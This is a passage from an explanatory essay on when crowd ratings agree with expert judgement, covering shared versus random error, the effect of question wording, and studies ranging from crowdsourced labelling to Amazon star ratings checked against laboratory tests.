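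Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. A majority vote is reliable only if the voters do better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated (*The hybrid confirmation tree*, 2026). *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) includes a simulation of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million cases. When the simulated advisers had a correlation of 0.2, this happened about once in 2,000 cases, and at 0.5 about once in 66. A person who saw only the verdicts would mistake the advisers' agreement in these cases for certainty.

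Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, tested copying with real people. Nearly 2,000 online workers answered questions from a set of 1,000, on topics from celebrities' ages to dog breeds. Some worked alone. Others first saw the crowd's answer so far, the three most recent answers, or three answers from the most confident participants. On average, the crowd's answer to a question was more accurate than about 65% of individual answers. Over a set of 20 questions on one topic, the crowd did better than about 85% of individuals, because even the best individuals sometimes did badly.

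Showing people the crowd's answer so far made the crowd less accurate, while the other two kinds of information made little difference. The questions were factual, so the size of the effect may differ for matters of taste. But many review sites likewise let visitors see an item's average before they rate it.

Comparing several isolated crowds can distinguish copying from other shared errors. Simoiu and colleagues describe an experiment in which over 14,000 people could download songs they had never heard before, and some could see what earlier participants had chosen. Seeing those choices made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict, although the best songs rarely did poorly. Copied errors depend on who happened to come first, so a separate crowd would probably copy different ones. A misunderstanding that every crowd shares would not show up in the comparison.

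### How agreement with experts grows

Studies of crowd size usually report correlations instead of squared errors. The average of n crowd members' scores has a correlation with the yardstick of

rₙ = r₁ × √[n / (1 + (n − 1)w)]

where r₁ is the correlation for one crowd member and w is the correlation between two crowd members' scores. This is a relative of the Spearman-Brown formula. As n grows, the correlation approaches a ceiling of r₁/√w, which is below 1 if the crowd has shared error or the yardstick itself is noisy.

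In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) measured this growth. They took 100 news headlines that six experts had already rated for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated each headline, and all 7,000 ratings cost two dollars. The researchers compared both the workers and a single expert with the average of five experts.

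| Quality rated | One expert | One worker | Ten workers | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.459 | 0.444 | 0.675 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.583 | 0.537 | 0.746 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.645 | 0.563 | 0.776 | 2 |
| Positive or negative | 0.759 | 0.530 | 0.844 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.596 | 0.340 | 0.632 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | 0.201 | 0.496 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.711 | 0.418 | 0.689 | More than 10 |

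Four workers matched one expert on average across all seven qualities, but the differences between qualities are more informative than the average. Individual workers rated anger almost as well as individual experts did, while a single worker's ratings of surprise were nearly useless.

The formula suggests that shared error did not permanently keep the crowd below a single expert on fear. The figures for one worker and ten workers imply that about 15 workers would have matched one expert, and that the workers' ceiling was about 0.77. This is an extrapolation, but the same method reproduces the figures that Snow and colleagues report for intermediate crowd sizes on most of the emotions. The experts' agreement with one another implies that three of them together would have reached about 0.84 on fear, which is above the workers' ceiling. The figure of four workers per expert therefore does not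 mean that 12 workers would match three experts.

In another of their tasks, the only disagreement between workers and experts came from an expert error. Workers had to decide whether "president" in a sentence meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. They disagreed with the expert label on one sentence out of 177, by nine votes to one. The sentence began "The Egyptian president", and the experts had labelled him the head of a company.

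Some crowds match small expert panels. *Differential Effects of Visual-Acoustic Biofeedback Intervention for Residual Speech Errors* describes an earlier study in which online listeners judged whether children had pronounced "r" sounds correctly. The combined verdicts of 250 untrained listeners correlated at 0.92 with those of 25 experts. Nine or more untrained listeners did about as well as three experts, the usual panel in that field. This three-to-one ratio suggests that the untrained listeners shared little error on this narrow question, which most native speakers have a lifetime of practice in answering.

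A crowd can agree well with reference labels overall and still do poorly on one type of case. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, a crowd classified 198 ultrasound clips and agreed with the reference labels on 87.9% of them, compared with an average of 85.0% for six individual experts. The crowd was nearly perfect on clips without B-lines, the bright streaks that can indicate fluid in the lungs. On clips with separate streaks, it was right half the time, while the experts averaged 64%. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the crowd's overall agreement was high largely because easy clips were common.

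### Emotions in poetry

*PO-EMO* (Haider, Eger and colleagues, 2020) reports much weaker agreement for poetry. For each of 59 four-line English stanzas, ten online workers chose the emotions it evoked in them from a list of nine, including sadness, awe and nostalgia. The researchers compared the crowd's most common choices with those of trained annotators. Agreement rose roughly linearly as the crowd grew from four workers to ten, but reached a kappa of only 0.24, while the annotators agreed with one another at about 0.70.

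A straight line suggests random error was still the main problem at ten workers, because the curve should flatten once shared error dominates. Two separate groups of five workers also agreed poorly with each other, with an average kappa of 0.32 at best. Haider and colleagues think 20 or 30 workers might do better. Some emotions were already much easier than others. For sadness, agreement with the annotators rose from 0.47 with four workers to 0.65 with ten.

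The annotators' 0.70 is a questionable target for the crowd. These "experts" were university students of linguistics or literature, and their agreement on the first batches of poems was only about 0.3 to 0.5. The researchers then had them settle on a shared set of model answers and told them to follow it when in doubt. Agreement rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that this encouraged annotators to label poems as they thought their colleagues would.

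This training reduced the annotators' random error, but it may also have given them a shared error. If the labels are meant to record what a stanza makes readers feel, a labelling convention can move all the annotators' labels away from those feelings in the same way and still raise their kappa. The annotators also read whole stanzas or poems before labelling individual lines, whereas each worker saw one stanza out of context. The 0.70 measures agreement on lines and the 0.24 agreement on stanzas, so the difference between them does not isolate the effect of expertise.

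### Deliberate blur and drifting keys

With enough raters, random error nearly vanishes and shared error becomes visible. In *KonIQ-10K*, Lin, Hosu and Saupe (2018) came close to this while building a collection of photographs rated for technical quality. Eleven freelance photographers and at least 592 online workers rated each of 187 test images. The researchers rescaled the crowd's averages to fit the photographers', to remove the offset between the groups and any difference in how widely they spread their scores.

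The crowd's typical distance from the photographers' average stopped falling at about 30 workers, when it was 11.35 points on a 100-point scale. Part of that distance came from the photographers, because 11 people are few enough for their average to be noisy. Lin and colleagues estimated this noise at 6.63 points. Subtracting its square from the square of the total gives the crowd's shared error:

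s = √(11.35² − 6.63²) ≈ 9.2 points

Noise of 6.63 points in an average of 11 photographers also implies a random variance of about 484 for one photographer (11 × 6.63²). The crossover calculation can then be reversed to find how many photographers it takes to match a very large crowd. If the consensus of such photographers is the yardstick, the crowd has a squared error of about 85, compared with 97 for an average of five photographers and 81 for an average of six. The crowd would therefore be slightly more accurate than five photographers and slightly less accurate than six.

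For 137 of the 187 images, or 73%, the crowd's average fell within the range that another panel of 11 photographers would plausibly have produced. If the workers had shared no errors, the figure would have been about 95%. The crowd scored 27 of the other 50 images lower than the photographers did, and 11 of those 27 had a shallow depth of field, with the subject sharp and the rest blurred. Workers treated the blur as a defect, while professionals recognised it as an artistic effect.

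The workers' instructions listed lens blur among the faults to consider, so a worker who marked down a blurred background was arguably following them. Their apparent lack of knowledge may partly be a different reading of the question.

More workers would not have corrected this. *KonIQ-10k* (Hosu, Lin and colleagues, 2019), a later account of the same project, reports a correlation of 0.973 between random halves of the workers in their ratings of the full collection, so there was little random error left for extra workers to remove.

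The shared error of an ordinary crowd is probably larger than 9.2 points, because the workers in this comparison had already shown that they roughly agreed with the photographers about these images. They had to pass a quiz before they could start, and hidden test questions removed more of them later. The researchers had set the correct answers from the photographers' own ratings, and the 187 images came from that same set of test questions.

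A study of singing avoids that problem because its standard of accuracy does not depend on experts' opinions. *Layman versus Professional Musician* (Larrouy-Maestri, Magis and colleagues, 2015) used 166 recordings of untrained singers performing "Happy Birthday". Software measured how far each singer's intervals were from the correct ones and how often the singer drifted into another key. Eighteen listeners without musical training rated the accuracy of the singing on a nine-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of 18 music experts from an earlier study.

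The average ratings of all 18 untrained listeners tracked errors well, though less closely than those of just three experts. Their correlation with interval errors was about 0.79 in absolute value, against 0.83 for the experts. For key changes, the figures were 0.71 and 0.81. One reason for the gap is that experts gave lower scores for wrong intervals and, separately, for drifting out of key, whereas key changes had no detectable effect on the untrained listeners' scores once the researchers allowed for interval errors.

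If accurate singing includes staying in key, the untrained listeners therefore shared an error that would lead them to overrate a singer who drifts off key in small steps. Overall, though, they scored the singers about 0.6 points lower than the experts did, the opposite of the offset for films and stage shows. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues suggest that the untrained listeners may have been comparing the singers with pop recordings, in which very few pitch errors are tolerated.

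### Raters who agree and are wrong

So far the model has treated the crowd as one group with one set of shared errors. In *When Crowdsourcing Fails*, Burnap, Ren and colleagues (2015) found several groups inside a single crowd. They asked 181 online workers to rate the strength of eight load-bearing bracket designs from 1 to 5. All eight designs used the same amount of material. They took the right answers from a computer simulation of how far each design would bend under a load.

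The researchers expected a few workers to understand structures and the rest to guess. Guesses scatter, so workers who knew the answer should have stood out by their consistency. The researchers built a statistical model that used only the ratings to estimate each worker's expertise and gave the apparent experts more weight. In simulated crowds that fitted this description, the model outperformed a plain average as long as there were enough experts. With the real crowd it did much worse than the average, with a mean squared error of 1.728 compared with 1.001.

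To find out why, Burnap and colleagues looked for clusters of workers who had given similar ratings to all eight brackets, and found five. One cluster was fairly accurate, with an error of 0.544. The other four had errors of 1.415, 1.652, 2.203 and 6.031, although their members also agreed with one another. These workers apparently shared mistaken ideas about what makes a bracket strong, rather than guessing, and the model treated their agreement as a sign of expertise.

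More sophisticated statistics would not have solved the problem, because the equation for a score adds the shared error to the yardstick value. If everyone in a group gives ratings that centre on 4, the bracket's true strength could be 4 with no shared error, or 3 with a shared error of +1. A method that uses only ratings can estimate the sum, but it cannot separate the two parts without an extra assumption, such as that the largest or most tightly agreeing group is right. In one of the researchers' simulations, which mixed perfect experts with workers who always misjudged one design, the model's estimates followed one group or the other, depending on the group's size and how closely its members agreed.

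The assumption held when Burnap and colleagues added ten simulated workers with perfect answers to the 181 real ones. The model identified the ten, and its error fell sharply, even though accurate workers were still a minority. But the researchers knew the ten were right because they had the results of the strength test, and someone who has such results for every item doesn't need a crowd.

Removing the four inaccurate clusters did not help either. The error of the plain average rose from 1.001 to 1.228, because different clusters had been wrong in different directions. If one cluster rates a bracket of strength 3 as a 5 and another rates it as a 1, each is off by 2, but their average is correct.

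## How trivial and substantive questions change the gap

Most of the workers who misjudged the brackets seem to have understood the question but got the answer wrong. Groups can also disagree because they are answering different questions, and then neither is necessarily wrong. Adding raters wouldn't help in either case, but clearer wording can at least get everyone to answer the same question.

### Merit or enjoyment

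Welsh suggested that professionals at the Adelaide Fringe may have rated merit while amateurs rated enjoyment, because a five-star form doesn't define what the stars measure. Personal taste affects both groups' ratings, but professionals also apply standards they were taught.

In *Crowdsourcing a Subjective Labeling Task*, Alonso, Marshall and Najork describe an extreme case in which people using the same form are effectively answering different questions. Suppose 51 men and 49 women look at photographs and say whether each one shows someone of the opposite sex. Every photograph of a woman gets 51 yes votes and every photograph of a man gets 49. Agreement is close to zero, although every answer is correct. The same can happen when people truthfully report their own enjoyment.

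Real crowds probably contain a mixture of readings. Let p be the share of raters who rate merit, while the rest rate enjoyment, and let ρ be the correlation between merit and enjoyment across shows. If the two kinds of rating are equally spread out and the crowd is large enough for random error to vanish, its average has a correlation with merit of

r = [p + (1 − p)ρ] / √[p² + (1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p)ρ]

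If enjoyment and merit correlate at ρ = 0.3, the ratings of a crowd that rates only enjoyment also correlate with merit at 0.30. That correlation rises to 0.50 if one person in five rates merit instead, and to 0.81 if half do. New instructions could therefore close much of the gap even if many raters ignored them.

Welsh left the idea for future experiments, and his data also fit other explanations. Professionals may prefer serious work to light comedy, and people who have seen few shows have little to compare a new one with. In a direct test, both groups would give both ratings. If amateurs and professionals still disagree when both rate merit, the wording of the form is not the main cause of the gap.

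### What a question is about and how precise it is

An attentive person can answer a *trivial question* from what is plainly visible in the product. A *substantive question*, such as whether the product is well crafted, correct or original, requires knowledge of the field. Either kind can be precise or vague, as these questions about a news article show.

| | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| **Trivial** | How many sources does the article link to? | Is the article neatly presented? |
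| **Substantive** | Does the headline overstate what the study found? | Is the article credible? |

A vague question lets raters choose their own criteria. If each rater chooses differently, the result looks much like random error. If most of the crowd reads the question one way and the experts read it another, the crowd has a shared error relative to the experts. Rewording the question may remove that error, but it won't help raters who lack the knowledge to answer. Someone who doesn't know what a climate study found, for example, can't tell whether a headline overstates it.

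People often claim that crowds agree with experts on trivial questions but disagree with them on substantive ones. Questions about personal preference fit neither category because they require no special knowledge and have no shared answer.

### Evidence from different tasks

In word-sense labelling, people choose which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. The workers who corrected the expert label for "president" in the study by Snow and colleagues had an easy version of this task, with about three senses per word. In another study, words had an average of 9.5 senses, and a few trained annotators did better than a larger number of untrained workers. Fort, Adda and Cohen (2011) draw this contrast in *Amazon Mechanical Turk* and attribute the different results to the difficulty of the task.

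This evidence supports the claim only loosely, because the harder task used ordinary words and so mainly required finer distinctions rather than specialist knowledge. Random guessing would also be right about one time in three with three senses, but only about one time in ten with 9.5. The two studies used different words and workers, and either difference could have contributed to the gap.

*Examining the Limits of Crowdsourcing for Relevance Assessment*, a study at the UK National Archives, is closer to a test of professional knowledge. Clough, Sanderson and colleagues compared two search engines on 48 popular searches of the archive's website. For each search, workers saw a short description of what the user wanted and marked the top ten results as not relevant, partially relevant or highly relevant. The researchers aimed for ten workers per list of results and compared the averages with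 the judgements of one expert, who had run the archive's search systems for about three years.

| | Expert | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of top ten results, engine A | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Relevance of top ten results, engine B | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Satisfaction with engine A (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 4.18 |
| Satisfaction with engine B (1 to 5) | 2.60 | 4.08 |

The workers and the expert both preferred engine A, so the archive would have made the same choice with either set of judgements. But the workers saw less than half the difference in relevance that the expert saw, and they were almost equally satisfied with both engines.

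Clough and colleagues conclude that workers could not distinguish between levels of very good results. Across searches, the workers' relevance scores had a correlation of 0.60 with the expert's for engine B but only 0.29 for engine A. The correlation for engine A may be lower partly because most of its results were good, so their quality varied little. On average, the workers' scores were further from the expert's for the worse engine, which they overrated. The archive still couldn't count on a similar crowd to notice a small improvement on engine A.

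Even the correct ranking of the two engines may be partly due to the large difference between them. Fort and colleagues cite a study of document-summarising software in which non-experts' ratings did not reproduce the experts' ranking of the systems.

Substantive questions don't always create a gap between crowd and expert judgement. Workplace-judgement tests, for example, describe a difficult situation at work and ask which response is best. When researchers made scoring keys from crowd ratings, the keys resembled those made by experts, probably because most adults have dealt with colleagues and managers. If so, a substantive question creates a gap only when the crowd lacks the knowledge needed to answer it, and people outside a profession sometimes have that knowledge.

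### Changing the question but not the raters

Most of the evidence for the claim comes from these comparisons between studies, all of which change the items and the raters along with the question. A cleaner experiment would ask the same experts and the same crowd both trivial and substantive questions about the same items. Some studies include part of that experiment.

Alonso and colleagues asked workers three questions about each tweet: how many hashtags it contained, whether it named a person, and whether it was interesting. Five workers judged each tweet. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random answers. It describes agreement between individual raters and, unlike Cronbach's alpha, doesn't automatically rise with the size of the panel.

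| Question | Agreement across seven runs |
|---|---|
| How many hashtags? | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Does it name a person? | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Is it interesting? | 0.03 to 0.19 |

Carelessness doesn't explain the drop. When the researchers removed workers who had miscounted the hashtags, agreement on what was interesting hardly changed. They then replaced "interesting" with six narrower labels, such as "funny" and "useful information". These labels improved agreement at the extremes but did little for the tweets in between. For recent news, agreement reached 0.38 on "worthless" and 0.31 on "important news", but stayed below 0.14 on the other four.

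These results show how the question affects random error, but they can't show a gap between crowds and experts because no experts took part. If alpha approximates one rater's reliability, then by the Spearman-Brown formula a panel needs three raters to reach a reliability of 0.90 when alpha is 0.80, and 81 raters when alpha is 0.10. A large enough crowd may still come close to experts even when its members agree little with one another, as the students did with short stories.

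The National Archives study compared crowd workers' relevance scores with an expert's. Half its searches were navigational, meaning that the user wanted a particular page, and half were informational, which required more interpretation of the content. The same pool of workers judged both kinds. Their scores correlated more strongly with the expert's on navigational searches than on informational ones, at 0.79 versus 0.52 for engine B and 0.47 versus −0.03 for engine A.

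The workers' ratings correlated better with the expert's on navigational searches, the easier kind, as the claim predicts. But there were only 24 searches of each kind, and chance could explain the improvement for either engine. The workers also understated the difference between the engines about as much on navigational searches as on informational ones. On a score that gives more weight to results near the top of the list, their ratings showed about 36% of the difference that the expert's did for navigational searches and 35% for informational ones.

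### Two kinds of expert on climate news

The comparisons so far have used a single expert standard, but Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used two in *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*. They selected 50 popular articles about climate and the environment, a subject on which scientists largely agree but the public does not. Their crowds were 49 students from journalism and media schools and 26 freelancers from the hiring website Upwork. The experts were three scientists with doctorates in climate-related fields and three journalists with at least seven years' experience, none of them science journalists. Everyone rated the credibility of all 50 articles from 1 to 5.

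The correlations below compare how groups ranked the articles. The crowd figures are averages over 100 random groups of 15 people.

| Group | Average rating | Agreement within group | Correlation with journalists | Correlation with scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 3.49 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Upwork freelancers | 3.34 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Journalists | 3.60 | 0.83 | – | 0.77 |
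| Scientists | 3.21 | 0.75 | 0.77 | – |

With 15 members, either crowd's ratings were closer to the journalists' than the scientists' ratings were. A study that recruited only journalists as experts could have concluded that crowds are a good substitute for experts, even though the same crowd ratings differed substantially from the scientists'. Increasing the crowd from 15 to 25 did not bring its ratings closer to the scientists'.

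The crowds' ratings correlate more with the journalists' than with the scientists' even after correcting for noise. If the agreement figures approximate the reliability of one rater, the averages of three journalists, three scientists and 15 crowd members have reliabilities of about 0.94, 0.90 and 0.93. Correcting for these raises the crowds' correlation with the journalists from about 0.87 to 0.93, and with the scientists from 0.72 to 0.79. Three people are a small sample of any profession, though. One of the scientists, whose background was in social science and environmental studies, agreed less with the other two than they did with the rest of the panel.

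The experts left 147 comments explaining their ratings. Journalists most often mentioned the publication's reputation, while scientists most often mentioned evidence, such as citations and quotations from experts. All three journalists gave one BBC article a 5, with one citing the BBC's name, while all three scientists gave it a 3. One scientist objected that the word "hothouse" in the headline suggested runaway warming, which cannot happen on Earth. But the scientists rated an article in the *Daily Wire*, a right-leaning outlet, 1.67 points higher on average than the journalists did. The scientists considered it a reasonable report of a study, while the journalists marked it down for its lack of original reporting and for where it appeared.

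Many readers know the BBC's reputation, but few can spot an error in a headline about climate physics. The question "How credible is this article?" therefore seems to have been closer to trivial as the journalists read it and more substantive as the scientists read it. Bhuiyan and colleagues think this may be why the crowds' ratings were closer to the journalists', but this explanation is a guess because the crowd members did not explain their ratings. Republicans in the crowds also disagreed with both expert panels slightly more than Democrats did, though this may only happen with subjects as politicised as climate change.

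The researchers also compared how the crowds and the journalists classified the articles as news or opinion, a comparison in which little differs except the question. Individual crowd members agreed about as weakly on this classification (0.43 for students and 0.49 for freelancers) as on credibility. But each crowd's majority verdict matched the journalists' on every article. The disagreement about news and opinion was apparently random error, which voting removed. Some of the disagreement with scientists about credibility, however, was error that crowd members shared, so averaging did not remove it.

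The crowds did worse with a third category, "analysis", which the researchers defined as a specialist's close examination of a complex event. The crowds labelled most of these articles as news. This looks like a move from a trivial question to a substantive one, although only eight articles were involved. The journalists also found the category hard, and their own agreement fell from 0.97 to 0.71 when it was included.

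### Narrower questions and countable facts

If people fall back on easy criteria when a question is broad, asking about specific features might bring them closer to experts. Bhuiyan and colleagues tried this by asking how emotional each headline was, how far it was clickbait, and how well it represented the article. Crowd members agreed fairly well about emotion (0.47 and 0.52), but their answers about it were only weakly related to the experts' credibility ratings. Their answers about how well the headline represented the article were the most closely related to the experts' ratings, but they agreed least on this question (0.16 and 0.19).

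Another approach keeps the broad question but asks trivial ones first. Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) tested this in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, using 14 Wikipedia articles that experienced Wikipedia administrators had already rated. In the first version, workers rated each article on points such as accuracy, neutrality and structure, and suggested improvements. In the second, workers counted the references, images and sections and supplied four to six keywords before rating the article's overall quality.

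| | First version | With countable questions and keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 58 | 124 |
| Ratings per article | 15 | 19 to 20 |
| Median time per rating | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Ratings completed in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Invalid comments | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Correlation with administrators | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Effort clearly improved in the second version, but agreement may not have. With 14 articles, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.04 to 0.81 in the first version and from 0.20 to 0.88 in the second. The rating question and the number of raters also changed between versions, so the countable questions may not explain all of the improvement.

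The added questions could have helped in two ways. Faking an answer now took about as much work as giving an honest one, which would reduce random error. Counting references and sections also drew workers' attention to things that administrators consider when they judge quality, which would reduce shared error. Discarding the invalid ratings from the first version might have shown which effect mattered more, but Kittur and colleagues had too few valid ratings left for a robust analysis. Eight workers had produced 73% of the suspect ratings, so a good part of the original problem may have been a few people rushing for payment.

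### Criteria and rubrics

With criteria, raters know what to look for but don't have to count anything. In *Supporting Answerers with Feedback in Social Q&A*, Frens, Walker and Hsieh (2018) had workers rate 273 answers from Brainly, a website where students help one another with homework. Some workers gave an overall rating with no guidance, and others gave one after reading three criteria: whether the answer met the asker's need, whether the asker could understand it, and whether it would help with similar problems. A third group rated the answers on each criterion separately.

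The criteria made workers stricter, lowering the average overall rating from 3.98 stars to 3.78. Agreement among workers, measured by Cronbach's alpha for panels of three, rose slightly from 0.49 to 0.57.

To check accuracy, the researchers rated 50 of the answers on each criterion themselves and treated their ratings as the expert standard. The workers' ratings correlated with theirs at 0.62. The researchers didn't compare the ratings made without criteria to expert ratings, so the study can't show that criteria narrowed the gap.

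| Criterion | Experts' average | Workers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the asker's need | 4.25 | 4.17 |
| Understandable | 4.16 | 4.02 |
| Helps with similar problems | 2.88 | 3.39 |

Here the answers and raters stayed the same while the question changed. The workers' ratings were close to the experts' on the first two criteria but half a star higher on the third, which arguably requires the most knowledge of the subject and of how people learn. These are differences in average rating, and workers could still have ranked the answers correctly on all three criteria.

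The workers' unguided ratings correlated at only 0.23 with those from Brainly's own users. One reason is that 87% of the users' ratings were five stars, which left little variation to match. Interviews with 15 people who wrote answers suggest another reason. They cared most about giving the asker what he or she wanted, which was sometimes just the answer. One complained of getting a low score for not explaining more than the asker had requested. This resembles Welsh's distinction between merit and enjoyment, because an answer can satisfy the asker and still teach him or her little.

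*Almost an Expert* (Yuan, Luther and Krause, 2016) reports a better-controlled test in design. Experts and novices critiqued a visual design, either with or without a rubric written by experts, and student designers rated the feedback. The students rated critiques from novices who used the rubric as valuable as the experts'. According to Frens and colleagues, novices without criteria had tended to comment on surface features. The rubric seems to have directed them towards more substantive matters, but the students were rating how useful they found the comments, and they may not notice when a critique is wrong.

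Someone with knowledge of the field still has to write the rubric, and it may not suit other kinds of design, as Krause, Garncarz and colleagues point out in *Critique style guide*. Naming a criterion also doesn't give people the knowledge to apply it. Mesbah (2023) cites studies in which workers tended to underestimate the cost of carrying out an idea. Asking them explicitly about feasibility would make the question clearer, but they still wouldn't know the cost.

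### Written reasons

Asking raters to justify each answer can reveal whether they understood the question. In *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) had five workers judge the relevance of each of nearly 5,000 web pages to a search topic and copy two or three sentences from the page to support their answer. The majority answer matched an official assessor's on 80% of pages, compared with 92% in the researchers' earlier study of a different set of pages.

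Neither figure shows whether giving reasons improves agreement, because every worker in the new study had to give them. On a sample of 370 pages, agreement with the assessors rose from 67% when workers jumped between topics to 78% when they finished one topic before starting another. The researchers think staying on one topic helped workers settle on how much relevant material a page needed.

The copied sentences were more useful for explaining disagreements. On a topic about identifying a Norway spruce, four workers chose the same description of the tree, but two called the page definitely relevant, one probably relevant and one probably not relevant. They had noticed the same facts but set different thresholds for relevance. On a topic about folk remedies for a sore throat, the official assessor apparently didn't count home or herbal remedies, though the topic description didn't mention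 this restriction.

Kutlu and colleagues examined 200 pages on which the crowd and the assessor disagreed, and sided with the assessor on 51.5% of them. They attributed 21.5% to a mistake by the assessor and 20% to a different but reasonable view of relevance. Their own judgements are fallible too, but counting every disagreement as a crowd error would have overstated how often the crowd was wrong.

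Sixteen of the 200 pages seemed to require expert knowledge. On these, the researchers judged 45% of the workers' verdicts wrong, compared with 37% across the whole sample, while the assessors' error rate fell from 21.5% to 12.5%. This fits the claim about substantive questions, but the assessors' 12.5% represents only two pages, and workers' errors rose by about as much on pages that were merely long or badly written. Most of the workers' mistakes on those pages came from overlooking relevant material, which more careful reading could fix, whereas just over half of their mistakes on pages that required expert knowledge came from misunderstanding the topic.

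## Star ratings of consumer products: who rates and what sways them

Shoppers who leave star ratings choose to do so, whereas the workers and students who judged tweets, web pages and climate news rated whatever researchers assigned to them. Shoppers also know the price and the brand, and they can usually see earlier ratings before adding their own. Laboratories have tested many of the products they rate, such as bike helmets and smoke alarms, so researchers can compare the star ratings with test results, which don't exist for poems and films.

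### From buyers to reviewers

Raters select themselves both when they buy a product and when they decide to review it. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) calls the first effect "acquisition bias": people who expect to like a product are more likely to buy it, which inflates its ratings. The second is "underreporting bias", which arises because people with moderate experiences often don't bother to post. At one large retailer, only 1.5% of buyers left a review, according to The Conversation's *How to split the good from the bad in online reviews*.

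Suppose 1,000 people buy a kettle and 1.5% of them post a rating, with those who love or hate it six times as likely to post as those who find it adequate. All of these numbers except the 1.5% are invented.

| Opinion | Buyers | Share who post | Ratings posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars | 300 | 3% | 9 |
| Three stars | 600 | 0.5% | 3 |
| One star | 100 | 3% | 3 |
| **Average** | **3.4 stars** | – | **3.8 stars** |

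Suppose 600 buyers of a rival kettle would give it four stars and 400 would give it three. Its true average is 3.6, which is higher than the first kettle's. If its buyers, all moderates, also post at a rate of 0.5%, its published average will be about 3.6, and it will rank below the first kettle. Ten times as many buyers with the same habits would produce the same two published averages, so this error doesn't shrink as ratings accumulate.

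Earlier ratings can sway later raters. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings* describes an experiment in which researchers gave some comments on a website an initial positive vote. Those comments were 30% more likely than untouched ones to reach a score of 10, when the site's average was 1.9. Voting on a comment takes less thought than rating a dishwasher, so the effect on product ratings may be smaller.

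### Amazon stars and laboratory tests

The marketing researcher Bart de Langhe chose a $300 car seat from a well-known brand over a $50 one from a brand he didn't know, after reading largely positive reviews of the expensive seat. He later found that Consumer Reports, an American organisation that buys and tests products, had scored his seat well below the $50 one for crash protection and ease of use (TED, *Use online reviews to decide what to buy?*, 2019).

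De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in *Navigating by the stars*, compared average Amazon ratings with Consumer Reports scores for 1,272 products in 120 categories, using 344,157 Amazon ratings in all. They chose "vertically differentiated" categories, in which buyers should largely agree on what makes one product better than another.

According to de Langhe in University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers' trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study*, the product with more stars in a pair had the better test score only 57% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. By the formula for pairs, 57% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, close to the correlation between students and poets. Some of these pairs must have been near-ties, which are easy to get wrong, but even when two products were more than one star apart, the higher-rated one tested better only about 65%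 of the time, The Conversation reports.

In about a third of the categories the correlation was negative, so products with better test scores tended to have fewer stars. This is weak evidence that stars are actively misleading for particular kinds of product, because the categories contained only about 11 products each on average. With so few products, chance would make roughly a quarter of the observed correlations negative even if the true correlation were 0.22 in every category.

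Which? (2019), a British consumer organisation, took 15 products that had failed its laboratory tests and found that every one had an average of at least four stars at one or more of four retailers. One of them, the worst laptop Which? had tested in over a year, averaged four stars across 484 Amazon reviews. These examples show that a bad product can get good ratings, but not how often that happens, because Which? started with the failures and needed a high average at only one retailer for each.

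### Small samples and resale prices

De Langhe and colleagues found that many products had too few ratings for their average to be informative. The products had about 270 ratings each on average, but a few very popular products can account for a large share of all the ratings.

Suppose that one product would average 4.4 stars and another 4.2 if every buyer rated them, and that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars. The second product would have the higher average about 30% of the time with 20 ratings each, but less than 1% of the time with 500 each.

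Ratings matched test scores better as the number of ratings grew, but noise explained only part of the mismatch. Even when a product had many ratings that closely agreed, they still matched the tests poorly, according to an Ars Technica report by Cathleen O'Grady, which Low (2016) reproduces in *User Ratings Are Unreliable*. In terms of the error model, buyers shared an error relative to the tests.

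Shoppers relied heavily on the average rating even when few people had contributed to it. Stanford News' *Online consumers choose inferior products despite evidence of their poor quality* describes experiments in which participants took a large number of reviews as a sign of quality, when it is a sign of how precise the average is. The researchers then checked more than 350,000 Amazon products and found no relationship between a product's number of reviews and its rating. Popularity therefore seems a poorer guide on Amazon than Welsh thought it was at the Adelaide Fringe.

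The comparison with Consumer Reports depends on the magazine's choice of tests, so de Langhe and colleagues also compared star ratings with resale prices. Products that work well and last should keep more of their value, so ratings that reflected those qualities should predict resale prices, but they didn't. Resale price is also an imperfect measure, because second-hand buyers pay for brand and looks as well, but its flaws differ from those of a laboratory test.

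### Price and brand

Among products with the same test score, the more expensive ones and those from premium brands had higher star ratings. Brand image explained much more of the variation in star ratings than test scores did. Price predicted test scores better than star ratings did, according to The Fiscal Times.

An early talk about the project, *Navigating by the Stars*, reported that shoppers expect the opposite pattern because they believe ratings reflect value for money, or quality minus price. If that were true, the more expensive of two equally good products should have fewer stars. De Langhe and colleagues concluded that price and brand influence people's ratings.

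Ying Zeng and her co-authors ran six studies with products such as power banks, projectors and maps, summarised in University of Colorado Boulder's *You're probably misreading online reviews. Here's why* (2025). Some participants rated products they had used, and others judged quality from those ratings. Raters were harsher on higher-priced products, apparently because they expected more for their money. Readers didn't allow for this, so they underestimated the quality of the expensive products.

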